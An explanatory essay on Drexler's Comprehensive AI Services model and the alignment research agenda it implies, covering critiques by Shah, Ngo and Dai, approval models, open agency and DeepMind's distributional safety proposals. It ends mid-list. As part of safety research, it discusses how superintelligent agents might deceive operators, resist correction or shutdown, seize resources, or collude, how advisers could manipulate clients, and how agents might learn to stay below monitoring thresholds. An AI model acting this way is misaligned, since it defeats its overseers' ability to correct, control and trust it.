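# What the comprehensive AI services model implies for alignment research priorities

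## The services model and why it bears on research priorities

The services model is an account of how very capable AI might develop. K. Eric Drexler published it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI can match and then exceed people at every kind of task through a growing collection of task-focused systems, which he named Comprehensive AI Services. On this view, nobody needs to build a single general machine with goals of its own, and AI safety researchers may want to change what they work on. Drexler wrote the report as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to those researchers.

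### The self-improving agent

In the 1960s I. J. Good noted that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured this happening within a single system that rewrites itself, becomes far more capable than people, and pursues one overall goal in the world.

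A unified agent, which Drexler calls an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), is a single general AI system that plans over long periods in pursuit of open-ended goals. An open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has no natural stopping point in time, scope or resources. Theorists usually gave the agent a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

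Such agents are a worry even without malice. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal. By default, then, a superintelligent agent would have reason to take resources that people are using, to deceive its operators, and to resist their attempts to change it. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals would all find them useful.

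Soares and Fallenstein drew three research questions from this: how designers can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify good goals formally, and how they can make sure the agent helps them correct their mistakes. They didn't think testing would be enough. One of their examples was a search algorithm from 2002 that was supposed to make an oscillator, but turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Since little was known about how anyone would build a smarter-than-human system, they worked on theory, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, or about another agent more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) also lists papers on value learning and on "corrigibility", which means accepting correction. The agenda left out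 program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial, because many others were already studying it.

Work on self-modification used the same picture. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) formally models agents that can change their own future policy or utility function, and argues that designers who ignore this possibility will probably give their agents faulty values.

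This was never the whole field. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on a new agenda on machine-learning systems. But agents stayed near the centre of the field even as the methods changed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that behave as their users intend. All of this work can fairly be called agent alignment research, since it aims to give a capable, goal-pursuing system the goals its makers want it to have.

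### Services, and a service that builds them

Drexler (2018) offered a simple explanation for the focus on agents in his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the later report. When people first thought about advanced AI, there were no examples to look at, so they abstracted from the intelligent actors they knew, human beings. By 2018 there were real systems to look at, which came out of research and development and performed tasks.

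An AI service is a system that does a particular task with bounds on the result it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the system receives text, produces a version in another language, and is then finished. A better translator would need a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, perhaps more than any person has, but that knowledge would not give it a goal beyond translating. If its developers reward both quality and efficiency, optimising harder should make it narrower, because computation spent on anything else is waste. Drexler compares this with a race car, which is too specialised to be used as a bus.

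Drexler granted that one can describe a service as a rational agent, but thought that the description carries little information. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Even a system that does nothing, or acts only once, meets these conditions. Many rational agents also do not form one large agent, because they can compete, or one can propose a plan while another criticises it, and a user can consult either of them separately.

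Drexler argues that a collection of narrow AI services can be general because developing a new service is itself a task, and AI systems can take over its parts. These include interpreting the request, asking for clarification, proposing designs, building, testing, and upgrading the product after release. People will always want tasks done that no existing service covers. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that when such a task comes up, the service that creates services trains a new system for it or combines existing ones. The collection can therefore do anything, even if no single service can. For this reason, Drexler says that "comprehensive" in the model's name serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

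The services model still allows for an intelligence explosion, but across AI research as a whole rather than inside a single system. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network architectures and laying out chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. Drexler could already cite work from 2017 in which automated search found better architectures. As AI speeds up more of these jobs, the improvements go into a common stock of tools, which speeds up the next round. This is recursive technology improvement, as distinct from self-improvement, in which one system holds both the machinery of research and its results, and changes itself. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent writing, counts among his insights that recursive technology improvement looks much more inevitable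 than self-improvement.

Part of Drexler's argument is economic. He distinguishes the ability to learn, for which we call a child intelligent, from competence, for which we call an expert intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. If N self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, for example, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and each carries 1/N of the training cost, so a car that learned only from its own trips couldn't keep up.

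The slides for a January 2019 workshop talk, Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set the two pictures side by side. The main contrasts are these:

| | Unified agent | System of services |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging actions | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More focus and effectiveness |
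| What improves | The agent itself | AI research and development |
| Take-off | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, possibly swift |
| Developers' experience | Unprecedented | Extensive and incremental |

The services model describes "swift" progress, though readers sometimes take it for a forecast of slow progress. Drexler expected that people could let basic research run fast with little oversight, and would keep their guidance for the applications that affect the world.

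The services model includes any number of agents, as products with bounded tasks. Drexler calls a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals, so a self-driving car counts as one. The model rules out only the need for a unified agent. Drexler thought people would probably build one anyway unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to, and he saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

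### Forecast and advice

Drexler described his model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI already develops as services and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent ability. The prescriptive claim is that developers should keep to this pattern because it lets them test components separately, have systems check one another, and avoid the dangers of a unified agent.

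If companies build unified agents, Drexler's forecast will have failed, but his advice might still be good. It would be harder to follow, though, and his case for it depends partly on the forecast, since he expected developers to accept a safety strategy more readily if it fit what they were already doing. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after a number of conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) doubted many of the predictions but still found the model valuable as a research agenda and a reason to study AIs made of modular, bounded parts.

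### From the model to research priorities

By Drexler's own account the sections of his report are often only loosely connected, and the argument about priorities runs through several of them. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI services will cover nearly all tasks, including the tasks of AI research, before anyone can build a unified agent of comparable ability.
2. Services in combination can do whatever a unified agent could usefully do, so there is little practical reason to build one.
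3. A service with a bounded task has no use for extra resources, self-preservation or deception, so it lacks the classic dangers.
4. The leading risks are therefore faulty services (including services that interact badly), people who use services to do harm, and open-ended agents that somebody builds on purpose.
5. Safety effort should follow those risks.

In practice, step 5 means more research on service reliability, which covers specifying, testing, monitoring and combining task-focused systems so that they behave as expected. It also means more work on governance of use, which covers the rules, institutions and technical measures that limit what people do with AI services. Drexler had his own research list, but he mainly asked for a wider portfolio. He kept a place for agent alignment research, which could extend the range of safe agents and show where combinations of services might start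 to behave like dangerous agents. The conclusion that agent alignment should get a smaller share depends on the further assumption that researchers and money are limited, which is true but is a different kind of claim from the other four.

Step 1 has drawn the least opposition. Ngo broadly accepted that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system arrived. The dispute is over how long the gap between the two would last. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't connect a planning service to an executing service and the internet as soon as both existed. Unified agents would then arrive almost at the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare defences. Shah suspected that planning over very long periods is more fundamentally hard, but couldn't really explain why. He agreed that this was an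 important crux, a question whose answer would change what a person thinks should be done.

Shah and Ngo rejected step 2. In their experience of machine learning, a system trained on a whole job tends to beat one that people assemble from parts they understand, so they expected unified systems to overtake collections of services eventually. If they are right, the services model and its priorities apply only to an early period. Drexler thought that a unified agent only seems simpler because all the same machinery is inside an opaque box.

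The dispute over step 3 is whether giving a system a bounded task makes it safe. Shah worried about learned goals, which arise in a model during training and may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. Dai's example was a planning service asked for a cure for cancer. The service does one job and stops, but its plan could still involve deceiving or killing people. Ngo's main objection, which also bears on the previous dispute, is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while it is difficult to combine weak ones into a system that can compete with a unified agent. A defender of the model therefore has to show that both steps hold at some intermediate level of power.

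Step 4 may be incomplete. Dai objected to sharply separating what AI systems do from what people choose to do with them, because AI can also change the world faster than human judgement can cope with. Ngo expected companies to remove people from decisions where they add nothing, until a set of narrow systems becomes one system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

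Someone can also accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Ngo argued, with less confidence than on the other points, that technical researchers should still concentrate on agents with unbounded goals, because those agents are much more likely to cause a catastrophe and a large risk is easier to reduce by a given amount. To illustrate, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. The argument fails if work on services turns out to be much more tractable than work on agents.

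As of December 2026, companies sell general models as services, and customers run the same models as agents. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his position, treats most of this "agentic" work as organised, task-focused behaviour, which would fit the services model. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes the leading American labs as automating large parts of their own research, with AI workforces whose only objective will be to make themselves smarter.

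## Making services and systems of services reliable

Drexler suggested that AI developers put more effort into automating their own research. He wanted safety researchers to do work that fits the way engineers build AI systems, so that methods for making services reliable would improve along with the services.

Probably the best argument for this programme is that developers have their own reasons to use its results. Nobody wants a translator that invents sentences or a car that brakes at random, so researchers who find better ways to test these products don't have to persuade companies to give up something they value. Drexler expected large failures to come after smaller ones in similar but simpler systems, which would let researchers study real mistakes while they still do little harm. This assumes that components that behave well in tests won't behave badly afterwards, which critics of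 the model dispute. Drexler also thought that ordinary AI risks, such as faulty systems, abuse and economic disruption, would arrive sooner than people expected, because automated research speeds up everything. Service reliability research would then be urgent even if the extreme risks turned out to be easy to avoid.

### Guidelines from good engineering practice

Drexler proposed that AI developers and safety researchers write interim safety guidelines together, beginning with things that good developers already do:

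- They try out whole families of architectures and tasks, and so learn what each kind of system can do and how it tends to surprise people.
- They build a system for a bounded task, then test and validate it before release.
- They put systems together from distinct parts, which they can test and upgrade separately.

Such guidelines would place very little burden on developers. They would help the public understand why current research is safe and get the two groups used to working together before having to agree on anything harder.

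All of this assumes that AI research at the time posed no catastrophic risk. Drexler believed this because AI systems had limited abilities and developers built and organised them safely. He acknowledged that the absence of current risks set a low bar for the guidelines.

The premise is weak today. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the point about limited abilities no longer holds. The point about organisation is weaker too, since companies now train a general model first and then adapt it to particular tasks. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models had made the risks of AI services more concrete and urgent, though he skipped the guidelines when he reviewed the rest of his report.

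The practices are still worth having, because testing parts separately remains useful as the parts get stronger. But writing down current practice promotes safety only if current practice is safe. Guidelines for 2026 would have to include steps developers wouldn't otherwise take, which would make the idea harder to accept than when it required little extra work.

### Limiting what a component knows and remembers

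Drexler expected that neural networks might stay opaque, so he looked for controls that work from outside a component. A component can't perform a task if it lacks the necessary information. It also can't pass on information it doesn't have, even if the components communicate in a code that no person can read.

He listed several ways for developers to use this:

- They can restrict what information goes into a component.
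- They can distil a large model into a smaller one, which limits how much information it holds.
- They can restore a component to a saved state after each job, so that it carries no memories to the next one.
- They can train it on a narrow curriculum and combine it with other specialists when a task is complex.
- They can reward low running costs, which discourages abilities that the task doesn't need.

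Other controls make a component's activity easier to follow. If a system can call on a good physics simulator while it is learning, it gains little by developing its own. Engineers can then test the simulator separately and see when the system uses it. They can also train a second network to look for a certain kind of information in a component's internal representations. If that network finds nothing, the information probably isn't there, unless the component is actively hiding it. And they can monitor which services a system requests. Requests about cooking and delivery are normal for a system that organises food production, but a request about synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

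Drexler also considered a much worse starting point, in which developers already have a powerful AI-improving system that they can't trust. They could go back to an earlier saved version and rerun its development several times with different data and objectives. The resulting versions would compete to produce the most compact system that can still learn a wide range of things. Strong pressure to keep that system small would leave little room for unwanted knowledge or hidden purposes. The developers would end up with what Drexler called a learning kernel, which starts out knowing very little.

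Drexler noted that listing these controls doesn't show that any of them is necessary or sufficient. The research task is to find out how well each works and what its drawbacks are. Some probably suit current systems better than others. Restoring a saved state is as easy with a language model as with any other program, but it's hard to restrict the knowledge of a model that has learned from text about nearly everything. Restricting knowledge also conflicts with quality in translation, his own example of a safe service, because translation improves with broad knowledge.

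### Approval models

A component with broad knowledge can still be useful as a check on the others. One example is an approval model, which is trained to predict whether people would approve of an action or plan. Drexler took the idea from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy could serve as training data. Developers could also run a public game in which people try to fool the model with difficult cases, then train it on the cases it gets wrong.

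An approval model predicts how people would react to a description of an action and its results, but it doesn't predict the results themselves. If a plan has a side effect that nobody foresaw, the approval model gives no warning. It should do better with the perverse plans that worry alignment researchers, because in those cases the planning system predicts a result that people would hate.

The approval model also doesn't have to predict every verdict correctly, as long as it can predict when people would care. Drexler suggested that a service should ask a person when the model predicts concern but can't confidently predict whether people would approve. One person's answer can train many copies of the service, so each user has to answer only a few questions.

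He thought approval models could support two earlier ideas. One was Stuart Armstrong's work on low-impact AI, which tries to minimise significant unintended effects and so needs some account of what people consider significant. The other was Paul Christiano's proposal for agents that choose whichever action their overseer would approve of. An approval model could give such an agent a reasonable first guess in situations its overseer hasn't yet commented on.

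Human approval is hard to model because people disagree and disapprove of one another's preferences. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but could be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. The classic alignment problem returns for those tasks, although he expected a decent approval model to prevent some of its worst forms.

By 2023 he considered approval models a reality, since a language model could already predict that people would object to turning the world into paperclips. He added that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so consulting the law would also help. But a system can predict an objection and carry out the plan anyway. The safety benefit comes from giving the approval model, or the people who read its output, the power to stop a plan.

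### When combined services begin to act like an agent

A system built from reliable services can still be unreliable. Drexler warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and called for further study of when this happens. He expected avoiding such behaviour to be easier than confining a self-modifying agent, because developers could notice which arrangements cause trouble and stop using them.

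One of his examples shows how little it might take to cause harm. Somebody gives a reinforcement learning system full access to the internet, including other AI services, and rewards it for money that flows into certain accounts. The system could learn to bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by crashing a power grid. Developers normally separate the training process from the product and the product from the world, but nothing forces them to, and in this example all three are merged.

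Drexler drew research topics from this, including models of how structured systems work, the conditions for problematic emergent behaviour, and the incentives people might have to ignore safety guidelines. He also wanted researchers to use models of unified agents as a guide to the risks of composite systems.

Drexler gave agent alignment research two jobs within the services model, although readers sometimes take the model to mean that this research can stop. One is to widen the range of agents that people can safely use. Researchers can do this by working out how to define a bounded task for an agent that maximises a utility function, and by aligning utility functions with human values well enough that agents can take on tasks with looser bounds. The other job is to find out which combinations of architecture and task produce the classic dangers, and how selection could produce strategic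 behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents. A proof that a certain kind of agent would resist shutdown is useful even if nobody wants to build that agent, because engineers can learn from it what to keep out of their designs.

In 2023 Drexler said more bluntly that his proposal was an addition to agent-focused work, whose importance he assumed and did not mean to debate.

### Biomedical research as an example

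MIRI's *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares, gives the example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. This instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. If one agent were to do the whole job, people would therefore have to explain human welfare to it first.

Drexler replied that it was hard to see why developers would treat biomedical research as one job. Even a single diagnostic technique takes several distinct kinds of expertise, and the field also needs people to allocate money, review proposals, treat patients and write regulations. AI systems could take over much of this work one task at a time. His research topics then apply roughly as follows:

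1. Several systems propose experiments, and others look for flaws in the proposals. The research problem is to keep the critics independent, since a critic with the same training and knowledge as the proposer may miss the same flaws or go along with them.
2. Advisory systems describe each proposal by its likely effects on people, and approval models pick out the ones that need close attention. A human committee decides what to fund. Researchers have to make sure that the advice is honest.
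3. Other systems carry out the chosen experiments in particular laboratories on fixed budgets. This is where limits on information, memory and resources apply, and where overseers can watch for strange requests to other services.
4. Doctors try the treatment on patients. Law and institutional rules already demand human oversight at this point, so the research is about making oversight work better, for instance by helping patients and physicians understand complicated plans. The usual testing and validation come in here as well.
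5. Clinics adopt the treatment. Developers pool experience from all of them, which brings rare failures to light sooner, and they test each upgrade before releasing it.
6. Throughout the programme, somebody studies the whole arrangement for agent-like behaviour. A funding system might, say, drift towards experiments that bring in more funding. Agent alignment research should help people to recognise such patterns.

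The honesty problem at the funding stage has a partial solution. Let A stand for the client accepting a piece of advice and V for the value of what follows, and suppose that nothing changes if the client refuses. A system trained to get results will maximise P(A) × E[V | A], the chance of acceptance times the expected value given acceptance. It can raise this product by finding better advice or by making its advice harder to refuse. If developers reward only E[V | A], the chance of acceptance drops out and the system gains nothing from manipulation. Drexler didn't claim the idea was new, and he warned that competition could still favour advisers that people find appealing over advisers that are right.

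The example is quite convincing about the kidnapping, because no system has both the whole goal and the means to act on it, but it doesn't prove that the whole arrangement is safe. Drexler granted that both safe and unsafe configurations are easy to imagine. He expected, but had not shown, that continued safety research would allow thorough automation at an acceptable cost. If he was right, anyone who still builds the unsafe version is a bad actor, and the remaining problem is one of governance.

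### Lee's four proposals

Lee (2021) tried to turn the services model into a research agenda in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Lee argued that services will probably come before a unified agent and are easier to make safe, and concluded that four areas deserve particular attention.

Engineers can first test an office-cleaning robot in a virtual office, where they expose it to unusual situations and reset everything when it fails. They then move to a real room with volunteers and a quick way to stop the robot. Random changes to the virtual office help to prevent the robot from learning the simulation's quirks. The robot's behaviour rules stay fixed after release so that the test results remain valid.

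Lee's transparency tools use the channels between services. Engineers may not be able to see inside a service, but they can follow what it passes to the next one and trace an error back to its source. They can also add services that predict how others will perform. For example, if a route planner's trips keep taking longer than predicted, conditions have probably changed and the planner needs retraining. Monitoring after release, Lee's third area, detects problems in rare cases that training missed and helps engineers decide when to stop a service.

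The last proposal, hierarchical reinforcement learning, depends on progress in the other three. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In the hierarchical version, a planning system divides a job into parts and rewards subordinate systems for completing them. Those systems can divide their parts further.

The first three proposals are sensible and mostly in line with Drexler's guidelines, but Lee was more optimistic than Drexler in some places. Lee expected a slow or medium take-off and thought that systems of services would always need a good deal of human input, while Drexler allowed for very fast progress with people outside the research loop. Lee also argued that errors in training one fixed model wouldn't compromise the models that receive its output. Those models don't change, but they may still act on the faulty output.

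Hierarchical reinforcement learning fits the services model less well. The subordinate systems have bounded tasks, but the planner at the top may not. A planner that learns to pursue distant rewards through other systems is close to what Drexler hoped to avoid. Developers would have to give the planner a bounded task too, or align it, which would require agent alignment research.

### What language models changed

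When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fit quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but by 2023 a single general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to a narrow role with extra training or just instructions.

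He also accepted that language models, which hold a great range of abilities in one system, significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a unified agent is no simpler than a collection of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. He noted that a model able to imitate all kinds of people could readily act out the worst kind of agent.

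In 2019, researchers could hope to make a component safe partly by making it narrow. Now the component is more often a language model that could do almost anything, and researchers need to keep it in a narrow role.

Drexler's answer was the "open agency", an arrangement in which AI systems and people fill separate roles, much as they do in a well-run organisation. It suits large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler argued that merging planning, decision-making, execution, reporting and auditing into a single opaque process for such tasks would have large drawbacks and simplify nothing. The separation is between roles, not between the systems that fill them, so every role could go to a highly capable general model.

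Under *the open agency model*, planning systems must write plans that other systems, and ideally people, can interpret, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. One commenter objected that a written plan isn't enough and that researchers should also apply interpretability methods to the model that produced it. That seems right, since a reader of the plan sees only what the planning system wrote.

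Drexler has continued to develop this position in the newsletter *AI Prospects* since June 2024. In "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" (January 2025), he argued that people can use advanced AI for safety without having to trust it, and in "Orchestrating Intelligence" (June 2025), that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* ties the essays together. It describes an arrangement in which competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, specialised systems carry out the parts with fixed authority and budgets, and other systems assess the results. Drexler claims that this structure can produce trustworthy results even if no single component is trustworthy, so safety tools could be as capable as the systems they check.

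Whether this works depends heavily on how independent the components' mistakes are. Suppose each of three critics misses one bad plan in ten. Together they will miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten, the same as a single critic, if they have the same blind spot. Drexler relies on diverse training, opposed roles and limited communication to keep their mistakes independent. How well these measures work with real models is an empirical question, and perhaps the most important one for his newer programme.

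### Networks of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a current version of the programme in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They cite the services model as a precedent but are more worried about it than Drexler was. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the summary.

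They argued partly that individual agents were still uneven in ability and that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than about three hours. That part of the argument quickly became outdated. Their economic argument has held up better. A company has no reason to pay for the strongest model if a cheaper specialist is good enough, so demand should produce many different agents and systems for routing work between them.

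People might not notice when such a network becomes generally intelligent. A developer can test a single model before release, but a network has no release date and may have no developer. Its abilities could jump when somebody introduces a better coordinating system. Tomašev and colleagues also draw on philosophical work about group agents, such as corporations, which can have goals that differ from those of their members. Drexler wanted people to study this kind of emergent agency, which here would arise on the scale of an economy.

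They ask researchers to design the markets in which agents deal with each other, and to back these up with minimum standards for each agent, with monitoring, and with regulation. The proposals for markets are quite specific:

- Agents work in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world.
- Each agent has a permanent identity that leads back to a legal owner.
- Before an agent takes on a high-stakes task, it puts down a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
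- Agents pay for harm they cause to others. One that fills a shared database with text 95% redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.
- Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously fast.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring which agents work together and looking for stable, tightly connected groups that can solve problems their members can't solve alone. They'd keep some alarm thresholds secret, since capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. They also want red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test groups of agents as well as individual ones.

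None of this would happen by itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which describes the sandbox economies that the proposal builds on, classifies them by whether people design them deliberately and how easily activity crosses their boundaries. In an unplanned economy with fully open boundaries, AI agents simply take part in the human economy, and the paper treats this as the default. A closed sandbox is safer but less useful, because agents create value by affecting the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses. They doubt that human checks on each output would be enough, since there could be too many outputs for people to check.

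Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets its holder charge more. That works only if customers value the certificate and if somebody can estimate the risks of a complex task beforehand, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is not always possible.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe. It proposes extending its governance framework to detect general intelligence that emerges from a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and others, on the danger that agents will collude or fail to coordinate.

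*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes designs but doesn't report results from testing them. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need developing, and they call for benchmarks and test environments. They don't propose market design as a replacement for alignment, since every agent must meet a basic standard of alignment before entering the market. Like Drexler's approach, theirs depends on different safeguards failing independently. Yet they see an advantage in AI collectives whose agents are copies of one base model, because copies are easier to coordinate. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a company that fills every role with the same model would lose much of the protection that separate roles are supposed to give.

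## Governing use and preventing open-ended agents

If the work on reliability succeeds, people will have services that do what they ask. Drexler wrote in the preface to his report that problems about what advanced AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, which draws attention to what people might choose to do with their new abilities. He also expected AI to play a large part in solving the problems that AI creates.

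People can use services to harm others or to build an open-ended agent. Drexler counted both as "bad-actor risks", but they call for different research. Societies have long experience with fraud, poisoning and sabotage, but none with a unified agent more capable than they are.

### Misuse, disruption and addictive services

Drexler's account of harmful use is brief, and he mostly named topics that he wanted others to study:

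- Bad actors already do deliberate harm with AI, and better services will help them in ways nobody has thought of yet. The same services could help to detect and stop them. Drexler wanted researchers to study threats and countermeasures together, and to look for new kinds of policy.
- Useful services can disrupt other people's lives without any malice. One person's service may threaten another person's business, job, privacy or military security. Both sides can have legitimate interests, so the open questions are political, legal and economic.
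- Some services harm people who welcome them. Drexler's examples from 2019 were games that AI makes more addictive, comfortable filter bubbles, and messages that AI optimises for appeal whether or not they are true. He thought that the policy questions here might be intractable.

Reliability research helps prevent only some misuse. A developer can put an approval model between users and a service, so that a request to synthesise a neurotoxin goes to a person for review. This stops people who depend on the developer's copy of the service, but someone running a separate copy can remove the check, and a more reliable service then helps them do more harm. So researchers also have to study who can obtain which services, how providers can recognise harmful use without reading everything their customers write, and who should pay when a provider has been careless.

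Approval models do even less to prevent addictive services, because the user approves of them. A model that predicts what the user's family or doctor would think might predict an objection, but then somebody has to decide whose opinion counts.

### How AI can make human judgement worse

Wei Dai thought Drexler had framed the whole subject wrongly. In a comment under Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Dai complained that only three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages dealt with what Dai calls "human safety problems". Dai had written two posts on these problems, partly in response to a draft of the report. Drexler had replied privately that they were critically important, but the final version hardly reflected them.

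Dai worried that people with good aims could also misuse AI, whereas discussions of misuse usually assume that users' aims are settled and that the danger comes only from bad ones. Human judgement developed in a certain range of situations, and AI can quickly move people outside that range. Machine-learning researchers call this distributional shift. Trained systems often fail under it, and Dai expected the same of people. A parliament that might regulate a new technology sensibly given ten years to get used to it may do badly if a technology of that importance arrives every month. AI systems could also talk people into new values, on purpose or by accident.

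Dai therefore wanted researchers to ask how to design systems of people and AI with the least total risk, without assuming that the human part works. This question is broader than how to keep AI away from bad actors.

Rohin Shah replied that the services model made him more optimistic about such problems. In a world of services, some already test, monitor and criticise the others. He thought it seemed fairly easy to add services that estimate how disruptive a new technology will be, check whether a plan closes off future options, or identify people's blind spots.

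Dai asked how anyone would build services that advise people about new technologies. There is little data on how societies respond to new technologies, and the past may be a poor guide to the next one. A narrow system could easily miss what is new about it. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one exists, AI will already have produced many of the technologies that people needed advice about. Such a reasoner could also replace many of the separate services, so the world might no longer fit the services model.

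Shah admitted he couldn't say how to build them. He generally expected AI to handle more and more complex tasks, perhaps by breaking them into simpler ones. Dai accepted this view and used it to raise a more precise worry. If complex services depend on simpler ones, the services that improve safety may be among the more complex, while many dangerous ones are simpler and arrive earlier. It would also be hard to restrict access to the simpler services in the meantime. Shah said this seemed right.

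That concession means that good advice may not be available in time, even if every service is eventually developed. Somebody therefore has to work on advisory services early, though they are difficult and less profitable than other products, or find ways to hold back the dangerous services until the advice is ready.

### Three strategies for prevention

A service that can build any AI system can also build a unified agent, so services make such agents easier to build. Drexler expected people to build them "unless actively prevented". Broadly, people can weaken the incentive to build open-ended agents, prohibit them, or prepare defences before they arrive.

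Let S be the date when services become good enough to design strong defences, D the time needed to deploy them, and A the date when someone builds a dangerous agent. The world is ready if A > S + D. Prohibitions and weaker incentives both make A later, which gives defenders more time, while research on defences makes S earlier or D shorter. These strategies are compatible.

#### Weakening the incentive

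Drexler thought that the practical incentives for building unified agents were surprisingly weak. People may build them out of scientific curiosity or because they have long dreamed of doing so, but armies, companies and hospitals want particular results, and they care about the quality, reliability and cost of whatever delivers them. If services deliver the same results, the strongest economic and military pressures don't favour agents.

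Drexler made a similar argument about handing strategic decisions to AI. People will delegate tactical actions, such as steering away from an obstacle, because speed often decides the outcome. For strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a person. He also expected senior decision makers to want to keep their authority.

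Drexler had taken a similar approach in nanotechnology, his earlier field. He first described machines that copy themselves, and later, after people worried about runaway copying, he recommended factories in which no single machine can copy itself. Developers lose little by choosing such factories. The comparison is less reassuring for AI because it's harder to tell what developers lose by choosing services over open-ended agents.

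This strategy needs mostly comparative research. Researchers need to measure how much performance a company loses when it keeps tasks bounded and lets people check the important steps, and then find ways to reduce that loss. If unified agents have a large competitive advantage, the strategy won't work for long.

Even without any such edge, incentives may not be enough, because they influence most people but a single builder may be able to cause a disaster. Suppose a hundred groups can build a dangerous agent, and each independently has a 99% chance of deciding against it. The chance that all of them decide against it is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

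#### Prohibition

A ban can cover the groups that incentives don't reach, but lawmakers have to define what they are banning, which is hard without a sharp line between services and agents. An AI system that manages an investment fund for one afternoon within fixed limits looks like a service, and one that manages it indefinitely for maximum profit looks like an open-ended agent. It's unclear whether a system that runs for a year, keeps notes and hires other services is a service or an agent.

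Technical researchers could help lawyers define open-ended agents by studying which architectures and tasks produce the classic dangers. Better definitions would let more harmless systems stay legal. Inspectors also need ways to find out who has enough computing power to break the rules and what they are running on it.

The structure of the industry also affects how AI can be governed. Drexler noted that automated research could remain spread over many groups, or a leader's private tools could improve so fast that everyone else falls behind. A few leading developers are easier to control centrally. Governments might instead prefer to divide complementary abilities among several organisations, so that each depends on the others and has to let them see what it is doing. Drexler left open which arrangement is better.

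#### Defences first

Drexler developed the last strategy furthest. He assumed that people might eventually have to live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values, and asked what would keep the world safe anyway.

By the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an AI agent has a "superpower", such as hacking or strategic planning, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler pointed out that an agent can be enormously capable by present standards and still have no superpower if it arrives in a world that already has superintelligent services. Its options would then depend on what everyone else has prepared.

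He proposed four kinds of preparation:

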